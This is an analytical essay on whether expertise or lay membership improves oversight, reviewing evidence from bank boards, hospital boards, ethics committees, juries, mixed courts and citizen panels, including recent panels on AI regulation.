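After the financial crisis of 2007–08, many people blamed bank directors who did not understand what their banks were buying, and regulators called for more financial expertise on boards. The evidence on whether this would have helped is contradictory.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, shows that large banks accounted for the pattern. Large banks with more experts had less capital to absorb losses, but they had not invested more in property.

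By contrast, large German banks lost less in the crisis if their supervisory boards had more relevant education and experience. Hau and Thum scored the boards of 29 banks on 14 biographical questions, such as whether a member had worked in banking or had recent experience of financial markets. Three of the questions were about education, six about finance and five about management. Many publicly owned banks had low scores, and several of them suffered disastrous losses.

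Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, repeated the scoring for 2023 and found only a slight improvement, although a 2009 law requires these boards to have the necessary knowledge between them. They also list later studies from other countries, most of which link competence to better results. They admit that this is not direct evidence of cause, but ask why successful banks would pay for competent boards that contributed nothing. One answer is that good candidates prefer to join successful banks. The effect of boards is also hard to isolate because public and private banks differ in many other ways, including who appoints the managers and what business they do.

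Their list is also less one-sided than their summary of it. It includes an American study of 72 bank holding companies in which more financial experience was associated with weaker risk management and lower share returns. It leaves out the work of Minton and colleagues.

The third set of results changed between draft and publication. Fernandes and Fich (2009), in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, counted how many years each outside director of 398 US banks had worked in finance, and found an average of 8.8. Experience made no difference to share returns before the crisis. During the crisis, when the average bank lost 40% of its market value, an extra 3.8 years of experience was associated with returns about four percentage points higher. Among banks whose directors had less experience than the median, 4.7% failed, compared with 1% of the rest, but these percentages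 represent only roughly nine failures and two failures.

In *Are outside directors with greater board tenure valuable?*, Fernandes and Fich (2023) separate experience that directors gained on their own bank's board from experience they gained elsewhere. The first kind was more useful. They report that banks with more long-serving independent directors took less risk before the crisis, did better during it and needed less help from the government. Hau and colleagues list the effects of financial experience gained elsewhere as unclear.

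| Study | What it measured | Link with results in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Minton and colleagues | Financial experts among a US bank's independent directors | Worse |
| Hau and colleagues, on the earlier German study | Education, finance and management experience across a German bank's supervisory board | Better |
| Fernandes and Fich, draft | Average years in finance of a US bank's outside directors | Better |
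| Fernandes and Fich, published | Experience gained on the bank's own board, and experience gained elsewhere | Better for the first, unclear for the second |

The conflict is therefore partly about what counts as expertise. Ten years on one bank's board looks more useful than a career in finance. Long service gives directors time to learn how a particular bank works, even if they arrived as lay members. But it could also be a sign that the bank was already stable and cautious.

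Differences in measurement don't explain why experts would make a bank riskier. Minton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been comfortable with complicated investments because they understood them, or may have been doing their job of serving the shareholders. They also looked for signs that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans, and found none.

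To illustrate the second explanation, suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 92 to depositors and lenders, leaving 8 for the shareholders. It can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 12.

- If the gamble succeeds, the bank has 110 and the shareholders keep 18.
- If it fails, the bank has 88. The shareholders get nothing, and the depositors and lenders are 4 short.

Counting everyone affected, the gamble loses 1 on average. But the shareholders' average outcome rises from 8 to 9, because somebody else bears part of the loss. A director who understood this and was loyal to the shareholders would vote for the gamble. A lay director might vote against it just because it sounded dangerous, and would unintentionally protect the public.

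Evidence from bond markets offers some support. *Does Board Independence Reduce the Cost of Debt?*, by Bradley and Chen, reports that independent directors chose policies that made companies riskier. Lenders charged companies with independent boards less when credit was easy or the company had little debt, but more when credit was tight or debts were high, because risk-taking would then come at the lenders' expense. This study also relies on the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, so it shares the problems that come with them, and its findings concern independence, not expertise. For banks, however, the earlier version of the paper by Minton and colleagues found that larger and more independent boards took less risk.

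The German results fit the shareholder explanation fairly well. The state owns the public banks and also pays for any rescue, so an expert who serves the owner has less reason to take risks. Comparing banks with more and less capital would be a stronger test. If experts were serving shareholders, they should have added the most risk at the banks with the least capital, where shareholders had the least to lose.

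If this explanation is right, the experts may have judged technical validity well, but they judged acceptability on behalf of people who would keep the gains and bear only some of the losses. More expertise would not have corrected this, though a different duty might have.

### Hospital boards

Hospitals are a better comparison for safety oversight, because researchers can look at how patients fare. Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas, in *Clinicians on the board* (2013), studied English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run state hospitals. Trusts with a higher proportion of clinicians on their boards had better quality ratings. The evidence for this link was stronger for doctors than for nurses and other health professionals.

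Every English trust must have a doctor and a nurse among its executive directors, so many of the clinicians on the boards studied were managers of the hospital they were overseeing. The study is good evidence that a hospital board benefits from having doctors on it, but weaker evidence on whether the independent directors should be doctors too.

A board also has to pay attention to safety. Jha and Epstein surveyed the chairs of American hospital boards for *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010). Fewer than half said quality of care was one of their board's top two priorities, and only a minority said the board had received training in it. Boards at high-performing hospitals were much more active on quality than boards at low-performing ones. Among the chairs at low-performing hospitals, none thought their hospital was worse than a typical American one, and more than half thought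 it was better.

Those chairs could have found out that they were wrong by asking how their hospital's scores compared with other hospitals', which any lay member can do without a medical degree. Board attention to quality may be linked to better quality because it improves care, or because managers who run a hospital well also put quality on the board's agenda.

### Boards and computer security

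Security breaches pose a different problem because better oversight may make a company's record look worse. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach. This link came mainly from recently formed committees and weakened as committees became more established.

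Companies that hackers often attack have more reason to set up a technology committee, and a committee that looks for breaches will find some that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A correlation between technology committees and reported breaches therefore does not show that the committees cause breaches. A company with no reported incidents may be secure, or it may not be looking for them. Similarly, a hospital that starts to record its mistakes properly may report more of them without making more.

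### What share prices reveal about safety

Most of the evidence on boards comes from profits and share prices, which measure safety only to the extent that accidents cost shareholders money. If a company poisons a river and never has to pay for it, its shareholders lose nothing. Even if it does have to pay, shareholders can't lose more than their investment, so the share price doesn't reflect any damage beyond that.

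Share prices also depend on what investors know. According to Minton and colleagues, before the crisis markets did not penalise banks for taking more risk. Boeing's shares climbed for years before two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. A fall in the share price on news of a director's death shows that investors valued the director, but they may know little about the board's work on safety.

Counting accidents directly would avoid these problems, but serious accidents are rare. Suppose 1% of companies have one in a given year, and a better board would halve that rate. A researcher would need about 4,700 years of company records for each type of board, or 470 companies for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. An industry with only a handful of leading companies could not supply that much data.

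Wang and colleagues could study manipulated earnings and dismissals because these happen often enough to analyze statistically. The nearest equivalents for safety would be how often a board delays a launch, how quickly the company fixes faults that inspectors find, and whether directors hear bad news before the press does, but few companies publish any of this information.

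## What lay members do in meetings: recordings and interviews

To learn who spoke before a decision, what they spoke about and whether anyone listened, researchers have to record the meeting or question the people who attended it. Profits, verdicts and scores do not show these things. Recording is hard to arrange. Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, mentions American ethics committees that reportedly wanted observers to get consent from every member, and from the researchers and funders behind the applications. Most of the evidence therefore comes from interviews and surveys, with a few recordings of ethics committees and juries to check it against.

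### Recorded ethics committee meetings

An American ethics committee usually assigns each application to two or three reviewers. The primary reviewer studies it closely and opens the discussion, the secondary and tertiary reviewers add their comments, and then anyone else may speak.

For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres, coded the transcripts, and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. The community members were unaffiliated and mainly offered a nonscientific view, but they were not necessarily lay.

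Community members were seldom primary reviewers and were hesitant about the role. As secondary or tertiary reviewers, they participated less than others in the same position but were more likely to raise confidentiality. When they had no assignment, they participated much more and talked more about the disclosures in the consent form.

The assignment may explain this. A designated reviewer has to comment on the whole application, including the dose, the statistics and the safety tests, while a secondary reviewer speaks after someone else has covered them. A member with no assignment can wait for a familiar subject and ignore the rest. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), a poster from the same project, quotes a lay member who thought secondary reviewing was for "the people that really should not be primary reviewers", such as lay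 people, pharmacists, lawyers and nurses. A member who sees the role that way will probably not say much as a secondary reviewer.

But chairs do not assign applications at random. They may give lay members the ones with least to discuss, and a badly written consent form may prompt a lay member to speak no matter who is assigned to review it. A committee could test whether the assignment itself makes a difference by randomly choosing which applications its lay members review.

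Members without an assignment also rarely say much, so a lay member can stand out with a few remarks. In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied meetings at eight large medical centres and found that primary reviewers and chairs contributed a lot and other members little. They suggest that smaller boards might work equally well, since the rules require only five members and some surveys report averages of fifteen or more. But if lay members contribute most when they have no assignment, a board that cut its unassigned members could lose much of what lay people say.

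The poster also shows that experts defer to other experts. One reviewer said that only the physicians on the board really examined the science, and that they mostly accepted a study if the National Institutes of Health had already approved it for funding. Lay members who rely on the physicians may therefore be relying on a check that someone else did months earlier.

In the early recordings, committees spent most of their time on reducing risk and on research quality, and less than the researchers expected on the wording of consent forms. Lay members' interest in consent may therefore cover a subject that other members neglect. Their interest in confidentiality may be easier to replace. *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* reports a suggestion that staff check privacy protections against a list, which would leave more meeting time for safety.

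Boards assign lay members very different work. One chair told Klitzman that the board preferred not to have a physician or scientist as primary reviewer, so community members sometimes took the lead. Other boards limit them to reviewing the consent form. Another board gives their opinions extra weight and postpones a study if the consent form is unclear. Klitzman did not compare the quality of these boards' decisions.

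A sensible compromise might be for a lay member to lead the review of consent and conflicts of interest, while someone else leads the review of the science. But everybody may then stop asking the lay member about anything else. Bruce Gordon, who chairs a board in Nebraska, complains in *Nurture input from community members* that these members "get shunted" into tasks such as the consent form.

If lay members comment only on wording, their committee will not find out whether they think a risk is too high, and it will miss what they could add to judgments of acceptability. Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated the risks of typical research as higher than federal rules would class them.

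### The Arizona jury recordings

Arizona let the legal scholar Shari Diamond and colleagues film the deliberations of fifty civil juries in real cases. Arizona jurors can submit written questions for witnesses, which the judge may refuse after hearing the lawyers' objections. Hans explains that these questions are informative because jurors who could not follow an expert might ask nothing, or ask only about superficial matters such as where the expert trained, while those trying to work out whether the expert was right would ask about the evidence.

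The fifty juries put 257 questions to experts, about five per trial. Only about 15 (5.8%) concerned the expert's credentials or experience. A third were about causation, such as whether an accident had caused an injury, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. In the jury room, jurors discussed credentials but also tried to judge whether the experts' testimony was accurate. Jurors who seemed to understand the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

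This is encouraging, because a group that follows its best-informed member can do better than a simple majority vote. Hans also reports that in the Delaware DNA experiment, the jurors with less schooling gained most from deliberating, as expected if jurors teach one another. But they started with lower scores, so they had more room to improve.

The percentages probably overstate jurors' ability slightly. Lawyers usually cover an expert's qualifications at the start of the testimony, so jurors have little reason to ask about them. The questions may also come from an unusually able minority, as they did in Delaware. Understanding and influence are also hard to measure separately when the evidence for both is the same conversation, because a fluent juror will seem to have a lot of both.

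Jurors who engage with the evidence can still get it wrong. The Delaware mock jurors argued about heteroplasmy in detail, and some repeated the prosecutor's mistake. The Arizona recordings are good evidence that jurors try to judge whether technical evidence is valid instead of just picking the more impressive witness, but weaker evidence that they succeed.

### Why jurors engage more

Jurors seem more willing than lay committee members to take on the technical substance, though the comparison is rough because Lidz and Diamond measured different things. One likely reason is that no expert sits in the jury room, so jurors have to work out for themselves whether, say, a chemical caused an illness. A lay member of an ethics committee can leave a technical question to the oncologist, who will almost certainly answer it better.

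Jurors also hear two sides argue the case. Each side has a motive to find the weak points in the other's evidence and explain them, so jurors start with a list of things to doubt. An ethics committee reads an application written by people who want approval, and no opponent comes to the meeting to criticise it. A jury spends days on one case, while a committee may get through several applications in an afternoon.

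Mixed courts, in which lay and professional judges decide cases together, help to separate these explanations because they have both two sides and a professional in the room. According to *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union* (Machura, Kutnjak Ivković and Hans, 2023), 18 EU member states use them for criminal cases. *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal* (Machura, 2016) explains that German lay judges have the same rights as the professionals to decide the outcome, the procedure and which legal rules apply. In the smaller criminal courts, two lay judges sit with one professional and can outvote the professional if they agree.

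In surveys, people who work in mixed courts say that lay judges rarely ask questions during the trial and rarely disagree with the professional judge or outvote him or her. The professional judge usually opens the deliberation by summing up the evidence, so the lay judges hear an authoritative view before giving their own.

*Die Rolle der Schöffen bei Absprachen im Strafprozess* (2023), a survey of almost 9,000 German lay judges about plea bargains, found that they seldom had the influence on the outcome that the law intends, and often took part only as a formality. Lay judges may have especially little influence over plea bargains, because lawyers and professional judges can settle much of the bargain among themselves. By contrast, *In the Name of the People* (2021) reports that German lay judges do contribute, most actively during deliberation.

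Sociologists explain this kind of deference with status characteristics theory, which concerns small groups working on a shared task. People expect better ideas from higher-status members, so they give those members more chances to speak and agree with them more readily. As a result, the higher-status members seem to have earned the deference.

American juries, which deliberate without the judge, reach a different verdict from the one the judge would have given in about a quarter of criminal trials. If lay judges formed their views as independently, they should also disagree with professionals fairly often, so the clarity of most cases probably doesn't fully explain why they usually agree. It must explain some of the agreement, though, because mixed courts also try people who have confessed, whereas most Americans who admit guilt never face a jury.

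Mixed courts therefore suggest that the presence of a professional quiets lay people more than the lack of an opposing side does. The comparison is imperfect because a German presiding judge runs the hearing and leads much of the questioning, so the two sides have less to do. Professional judges are also lay people on most scientific evidence, so lay judges who defer to them on it are deferring to their rank rather than their knowledge.

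Interviews with lay members of New Zealand's research ethics committees suggest that having more lay members helps them take part as equals. Between 1966 and 1982, researchers at a women's hospital in Auckland withheld treatment from patients with abnormal cells in the cervix, some of whom developed cancer and died. After an inquiry in 1988, the country gave lay people a much bigger role. *Lay members of New Zealand research ethics committees* (Gremillion, Tolich and Bathurst, 2015) reports that they now make up half of most committees and chair all the health ones. All eight lay members interviewed for the paper described themselves as full and equal members. But the sample was small, one of the researchers knew everyone in it, and nobody recorded the meetings.

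| Body | Professional among the deciders | Two sides argue the case | What lay people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ethics committees | Yes | No | Seldom lead reviews, and speak mainly about consent and confidentiality |
| Arizona civil juries | Usually not | Yes | Question experts about causes and evidence |
| Mixed courts | Yes | Yes, though the judge leads | Seldom ask questions or outvote the professional |
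| New Zealand ethics committees | Yes, but half the members are lay | No | Report equal standing |

If the professional's presence is the main problem, a chair could ask lay members for their views before any expert speaks, or collect everyone's opinion in writing before the meeting. Both take little effort, and lay members can still change their minds after hearing the experts.

### What members say about the role

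Interviews and surveys cover far more committees than the recordings do. In the 38 studies that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed, a common complaint was that scientists and physicians dominated the discussion. Lay members mostly concentrated on the consent form and relied heavily on the scientists for the rest. The review includes only work in English found by February 2022, and nearly all of that work relies on what people said about their committees. But the recordings also show that medically trained reviewers played a larger part than community members.

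Lay members often think of consent as their main job. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* (Allison, Abbott and Wichman, 2008) surveyed boards at the National Institutes of Health and found that nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists called consent their primary duty. Gremillion and colleagues describe a survey of 29 community members in New Zealand, in which 90% thought it very important to ensure informed consent, but only 32% said the same about ensuring that the community would benefit from the research. One chair told Klitzman that doctors know what all the words on a form mean, so they find it hard to imagine reading it as a patient would.

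*Lay REC members* (2013) argues that patients who have the condition would do this better if researchers involved them while designing the study. Lay members would then duplicate the patients' work, or might contradict it, so their purpose should be to make the committee's decisions transparent and accountable to the public. Patients are probably better at spotting an impractical visit schedule or a frightening sentence. But the researchers would choose which patients to involve, and may prefer agreeable ones, so an independent reader on the committee would still be useful.

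Many lay members are unsure what their role is. Tumilty and colleagues found that they tend to define it by what they are not, such as a scientist or an employee. One study in their review compared nonscientists on ethics committees with members of community advisory boards, which tell researchers what a particular community thinks. The nonscientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisers saw themselves as experts on their community. The two groups may have had similar schooling, but only the advisers had a role defined by something they could be expert in.

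British committees show the same confusion. Hapeshi (2014), in *Recruiting ethical expertise*, asked members of National Health Service committees in south-west England to rank statements about lay members, then grouped people who had ranked them similarly. Six views emerged, including that lay members speak for ordinary people, that they are skilled people who represent nobody, and that they do the same job as the experts.

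Hapeshi also interviewed ten members and concluded that they saw themselves as a team with different skills. The thesis proposes replacing "expert" and "lay" with "specialist" and "generalist". Specialists would be members with skills that the law requires, such as statistics and pharmacy, and everyone else would be a generalist, including nurses and lawyers. This would give lay members more to be proud of, but it would also let a committee fill up with health professionals more easily without anybody noticing.

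*The Work of Phase I Ethics Committees* (Humphreys, 2013) is much less encouraging. It draws on interviews with 20 members of British committees that reviewed only Phase 1 trials, which test drugs on healthy volunteers. Members gave the medical experts a privileged position, even though some were unsure who counted as an expert. Members were mainly concerned with the volunteers' safety, and much less with the readability of consent forms and the fairness of recruitment. Yet a separate body of experts already had to approve the safety and science of every trial. Members knew they were repeating its work but couldn't see how to avoid it.

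The two studies may have conflicting findings because they covered different kinds of committee. Safety is the obvious worry when healthy people take a new drug, so doctors have more authority in a Phase 1 committee than in one that also reviews questionnaires and physiotherapy. Members could also feel like a team while one profession sets the agenda. Recordings of both kinds of committee could settle this, but interviews cannot.

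### Training and respect

Few lay members get much preparation. Sengupta and Lo (2003) interviewed 32 members of 11 American boards for *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*. According to Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, only seven had received a formal orientation, which ranged from an hour's conversation to half a day with the documents. Ten had sat in on meetings first, and 23 had received something to read. One of the people Klitzman interviewed recalled the instruction "Just do what everyone else is doing", which leads new lay members to say little on a board where the others say little.

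In Japan, Setoyama (2017) surveyed ethics committees at 80 medical universities and 117 large hospitals and received 362 replies. The survey pointed to a need for training and to the burden of the work. Lawyers were common among the non-medical members. They may be harder to intimidate because they are used to arguing with experts, but they are not typical of patients.

Of the 32 members Sengupta and Lo interviewed, 94% described their experience with the scientists as positive and 88% had occasionally felt disrespected or intimidated, so at least 26 said both. One member, who had a research background but counted as a nonscientist, asked whether patients' failure to follow instructions could explain two adverse events in a drug study. The others looked at the member "like you just landed from Krypton" and carried on. It was a good question, and on an Arizona jury the member might well have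 led the discussion.

Self-reports like these are good evidence of how members feel and what they think they are there to do, and they can reveal questions that members were too embarrassed to ask, which recordings cannot capture. But they are poor evidence of influence. In the survey by Allison and colleagues, two-thirds of the nonscientists and more than three-quarters of the scientists agreed that nonscientists represent the community's views. When Lidz and colleagues recorded meetings, community members did not appear to be doing that. The boards were different, so both findings could be accurate, but members may also have been describing what they thought the role should be.

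Interview answers also depend on who gives them. Most of the people Klitzman interviewed were chairs and administrators, who have reason to say they value their lay members. Professional judges who call lay judges' comments unimportant may be right, or may not have listened to them closely. A better test would be to trace each change a committee demanded to the person who first suggested it, then ask independent reviewers whether the change improved the study.

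### Growing expert, or captured

The members in Sengupta and Lo's study had served more than eight years on average. In that time an attentive lay member could acquire something like what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, and learn to question scientists in their own terms. Machura points out that German lay judges also serve for years and gain experience from many cases, although many still report having little influence.

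Eight years is probably not typical. Suppose one person holds a seat for sixteen years while eight others hold the next seat in turn for two years each. On any given day, an interviewer will find one long-serving member and one short-serving member, even though eight of the nine people served only two years. Klitzman suspects that many outside members leave early because they feel unprepared or overwhelmed. Surveys of current members do not include people who have left.

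Lay members who stay may become captured, meaning they come to share the outlook or interests of the people they oversee. One chair spoke approvingly to Klitzman of clergy on the board who praised its studies in church and helped to recruit the patients they were supposed to protect. Another "community member" had been the board's administrator and then its chair, and now managed the office of a research company whose studies the board reviewed.

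Some community members are already scientists when they join. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining a hospital's board to represent the public after more than fifty years as a research scientist and 25 years on such boards. Butcher's physician ran the board at the time. A member like this can judge technical validity, which most lay members can't. But they don't add a lay view, and they may find it hard to oppose a friend or former colleague.

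New Zealand responded by limiting lay members to two three-year terms. This should reduce capture, but it also removes members at about the time they have learned to understand the science. No one knows whether six years is the right limit, because researchers have mostly interviewed members once instead of tracking them from first meeting to last.

The best length of service probably depends on the task. One member told Lidz and colleagues that to be useful he or she had to "stay as naïve as I can" when reading an application. That is hard after reading hundreds of consent forms. A committee could keep its experienced lay members to question the scientists, and test each consent form on a few people who have never seen one.

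## Citizen panels on technical questions

Citizen panels avoid two problems that lay members face on committees. The experts leave before the members decide, so no professional dominates the discussion, and most members serve only once, so they have little time to become captured. But panel members start with less knowledge than a long-serving committee member, and usually nobody has to follow their advice.

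### How a panel works

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised a fairly typical panel in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing what the country should do about AI.

The organisers sent a survey and an invitation to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and free to attend all four days. A weighted lottery then gave volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance of selection.

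| Group | People | With a university education | Placed themselves on the right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Available for four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Graduates were more eager to volunteer. The lottery more than corrected for this, but it could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as being unusually interested in or worried about technology. Those traits could matter a lot when only about 2.5% of the people invited are available.

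On the first day, a professor from EPFL explained how AI works and what it takes to build it, and two members of parliament discussed regulation and data security. The panel members heard and questioned more experts the next morning. They then worked in small groups to list the issues that mattered most, and cut the list to five on the third day. On the last day they wrote their proposals, edited the wording together on a large screen, and settled some disagreements by vote.

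### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976 Harvard planned to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. Critics feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that something "could crawl out of the laboratory", according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports. It also voted to set up a review board.

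Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. The city manager said in a City of Cambridge statement that he had rejected this because the supporters and opponents would try to sway the neutral members. He appointed eight residents, including a physician, a nurse and a structural engineer, but nobody who worked with recombinant DNA. They were all lay members for this purpose, although the physician started with some knowledge of the biology.

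The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Members also visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which scientists from the two sides questioned each other. By comparison, the Delaware mock jurors had about three hours.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, under rules slightly stricter than the federal guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine, two of the added rules required that the committees overseeing the research include someone to represent laboratory technicians and that everyone doing the work receive specific safety training. Technicians would be among the first people exposed in an accident, and they probably know which precautions their colleagues skip. Lay people can see why these rules make sense without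 understanding much genetics.

The council unanimously made almost all the recommendations law in February, and even Vellucci voted for them. By then the moratorium had lasted about seven months.

Scientists on both sides thought the board had done well. The Harvard Crimson reported praise from George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had campaigned against the research, and from Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department. Wald's praise is more persuasive because the decision went against him.

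Later events also support the board's decision. Recombinant DNA research has not caused the epidemics that critics feared, and the federal government relaxed its own guidelines within a few years. But this was only one decision, on a mostly yes-or-no question, and a guess would have had an even chance of being right. The board also started from federal guidelines written by scientists, so its success shows that lay people can examine and improve a technical safety plan, but not that they could have written one.

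### Consensus conferences

Denmark made this kind of panel routine after the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987. For each conference, about fourteen lay people spend two weekends preparing, write the questions themselves, and help choose the experts who will answer them. They then question the experts in public and write a report. The experts can correct factual mistakes in the report before the panel presents it, but they cannot change the panel's opinions.

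This last step is a safeguard that takes little effort, and other lay bodies could copy it. It also makes the reports harder to use as evidence of what lay people understand, since a report may be accurate because experts corrected it.

Researchers have mostly studied what consensus conferences change, and less often whether their reports are right. The political scientist David Guston evaluated the first American consensus conference, held in 1997, where fifteen people from the Boston area discussed telecommunications. He found that the members learned a lot but had little effect on policy. Danish panels had a closer link to parliament and sometimes more influence. After a 1989 panel opposed the general use of radiation to preserve food, parliament decided to allow it only for dried spices, though some politicians may already have opposed general use.

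Another way to judge panels is to give several the same subject and see whether they agree. Denmark, Canada and Australia held conferences on genetically modified food in 1999, and Edna Einsiedel and colleagues compared them. The panels shared many concerns, including labelling and regulation. This suggests that their conclusions did not depend entirely on who was on each panel, though all three could have made the same mistake.

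### Checking the facts in Oregon

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about two dozen voters spends several days studying a proposed law on the ballot, then writes a one-page statement for other voters. The state prints the statement in the official voters' pamphlet, with a notice that the opinions are the panel's own and not the state's, as Oregon Revised Statutes 250.141 requires.

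*Evaluation Report on the 2012 Citizens' Initiative Reviews* (Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, 2021) and later evaluations by the same team examined the panels' statements as well as their meetings, and judged the statements largely accurate. The team's field study, *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, also found that voters who read the statements knew more about the proposals. These findings are better evidence of quality than members' satisfaction, because members can be satisfied with a review and still produce a statement that misleads voters.

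A single error rate would be hard to interpret, though, because some claims are much easier to check than others. In 2010 a panel of 24 studied Measure 73, which would lengthen mandatory sentences for some repeat offenders. The Citizens' Initiative Review (2021) reproduces its arguments against the measure, which include these claims:

- The measure would cost $238 million over ten years. Anyone can compare this with the state's own estimate.
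- The money must come from new taxes or cuts to other programmes. This overlooks the possibility that the state's revenue might grow.
- Nobody convicted of a felony sex offence would have the opportunity for treatment. A single exception would make this false.
- Longer mandatory sentences have little or no deterrent effect. To check this, a reader would have to weigh a large body of research, which is a technical-validity judgment.

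The last claim probably matters most to the argument, and it is the one lay people are least able to check. They may only have repeated the witness they found most convincing.

One statement also contains too few claims to estimate a panel's error rate precisely. If a checker examined twelve claims and found no errors, the rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. With a hundred claims and no errors, the upper limit would be about 3%. Researchers therefore need to combine many statements, and to report errors separately for simple facts and claims about cause and effect.

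### Accuracy or an explanation?

The best-known early panels on AI were two British citizens' juries, which met in Coventry and Manchester in 2019. Some AI systems make accurate predictions that even their developers cannot explain. According to HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, the juries considered whether people should always get an explanation of an AI decision that affects them, even if requiring one makes the decisions less accurate.

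van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the results. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors compared three imaginary systems, of which the most accurate could explain the least, and voted on which they would prefer in four situations. Two were medical (diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients) and two were not (shortlisting job applicants and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme).

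Jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in the medical cases, but thought explanations were at least as important in the others. A stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly, whereas a rejected applicant can use an explanation to improve the next application or to challenge an unfair decision. This was a useful correction, because professionals often assume that the public wants explanations most in medicine.

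The juries also had some influence. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, helped commission them, and ICO (2019) used their findings, along with discussions with companies, to plan guidance on explaining AI decisions. Under the final guidance, published in 2020, organisations should consider the context of each decision, which is close to what the jurors had said.

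However, the jurors had to take the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as given. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, questions whether it exists, since organisations often assume that systems they can't explain are more accurate. If a simple system could diagnose strokes equally well, nobody would have to choose, but the jurors had no way to find out whether one could.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

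Most of the recent panels on AI want humans to stay in charge and stricter rules for riskier uses. It is much harder to tell whether anyone has acted differently because of them.

An Irish jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. It made 25 recommendations, published in February 2025, calling for strong regulation and for AI always to work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The European Union's AI Act had come into force the month before the jury first met, so later Irish rules would not necessarily be a response to the jury. A parliamentary committee has twice recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and again in June 2026, according to Fine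 Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Swiss panel proposed a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit companies' practices. It also wanted limits on what AI systems can decide by themselves. EPFL plans to publicise the proposals, but no public authority had promised in advance to answer them.

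Technology companies have taken an interest in a different kind of panel, the deliberative poll. Hundreds of people read a briefing, question experts and talk in small groups, and the organisers survey them before and after. The participants do not write a joint report. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The poll involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and three other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if, for example, the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026).

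The companies welcomed these results without saying what they would change. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results highlighted the importance of areas the company already focused on. A company that takes consultation seriously could publish a list of the product decisions it changed because of it.

Another poll, in October 2025, concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that help to make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, it had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups are an improvement because they help to separate the effects of deliberation from those of the news. The Swiss organisers found that members ended up more favourable to AI, but had no control group. The Colorado sample of 52 is too small for a precise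 result, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. When Colorado came to revise the law, the governor relied on a working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts. Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree On Fix For Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the changes the group agreed on in March 2026.

A British exercise came closest to an actual decision. In March and April 2026, 78 people attended workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff on how to regulate AI in healthcare. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI* (2026) reports that accuracy was their highest priority, as it had been for the juries in 2019. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician, and put safety ahead of faster adoption. They also wanted human oversight, stricter rules for riskier uses,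 and continued monitoring of tools in use.

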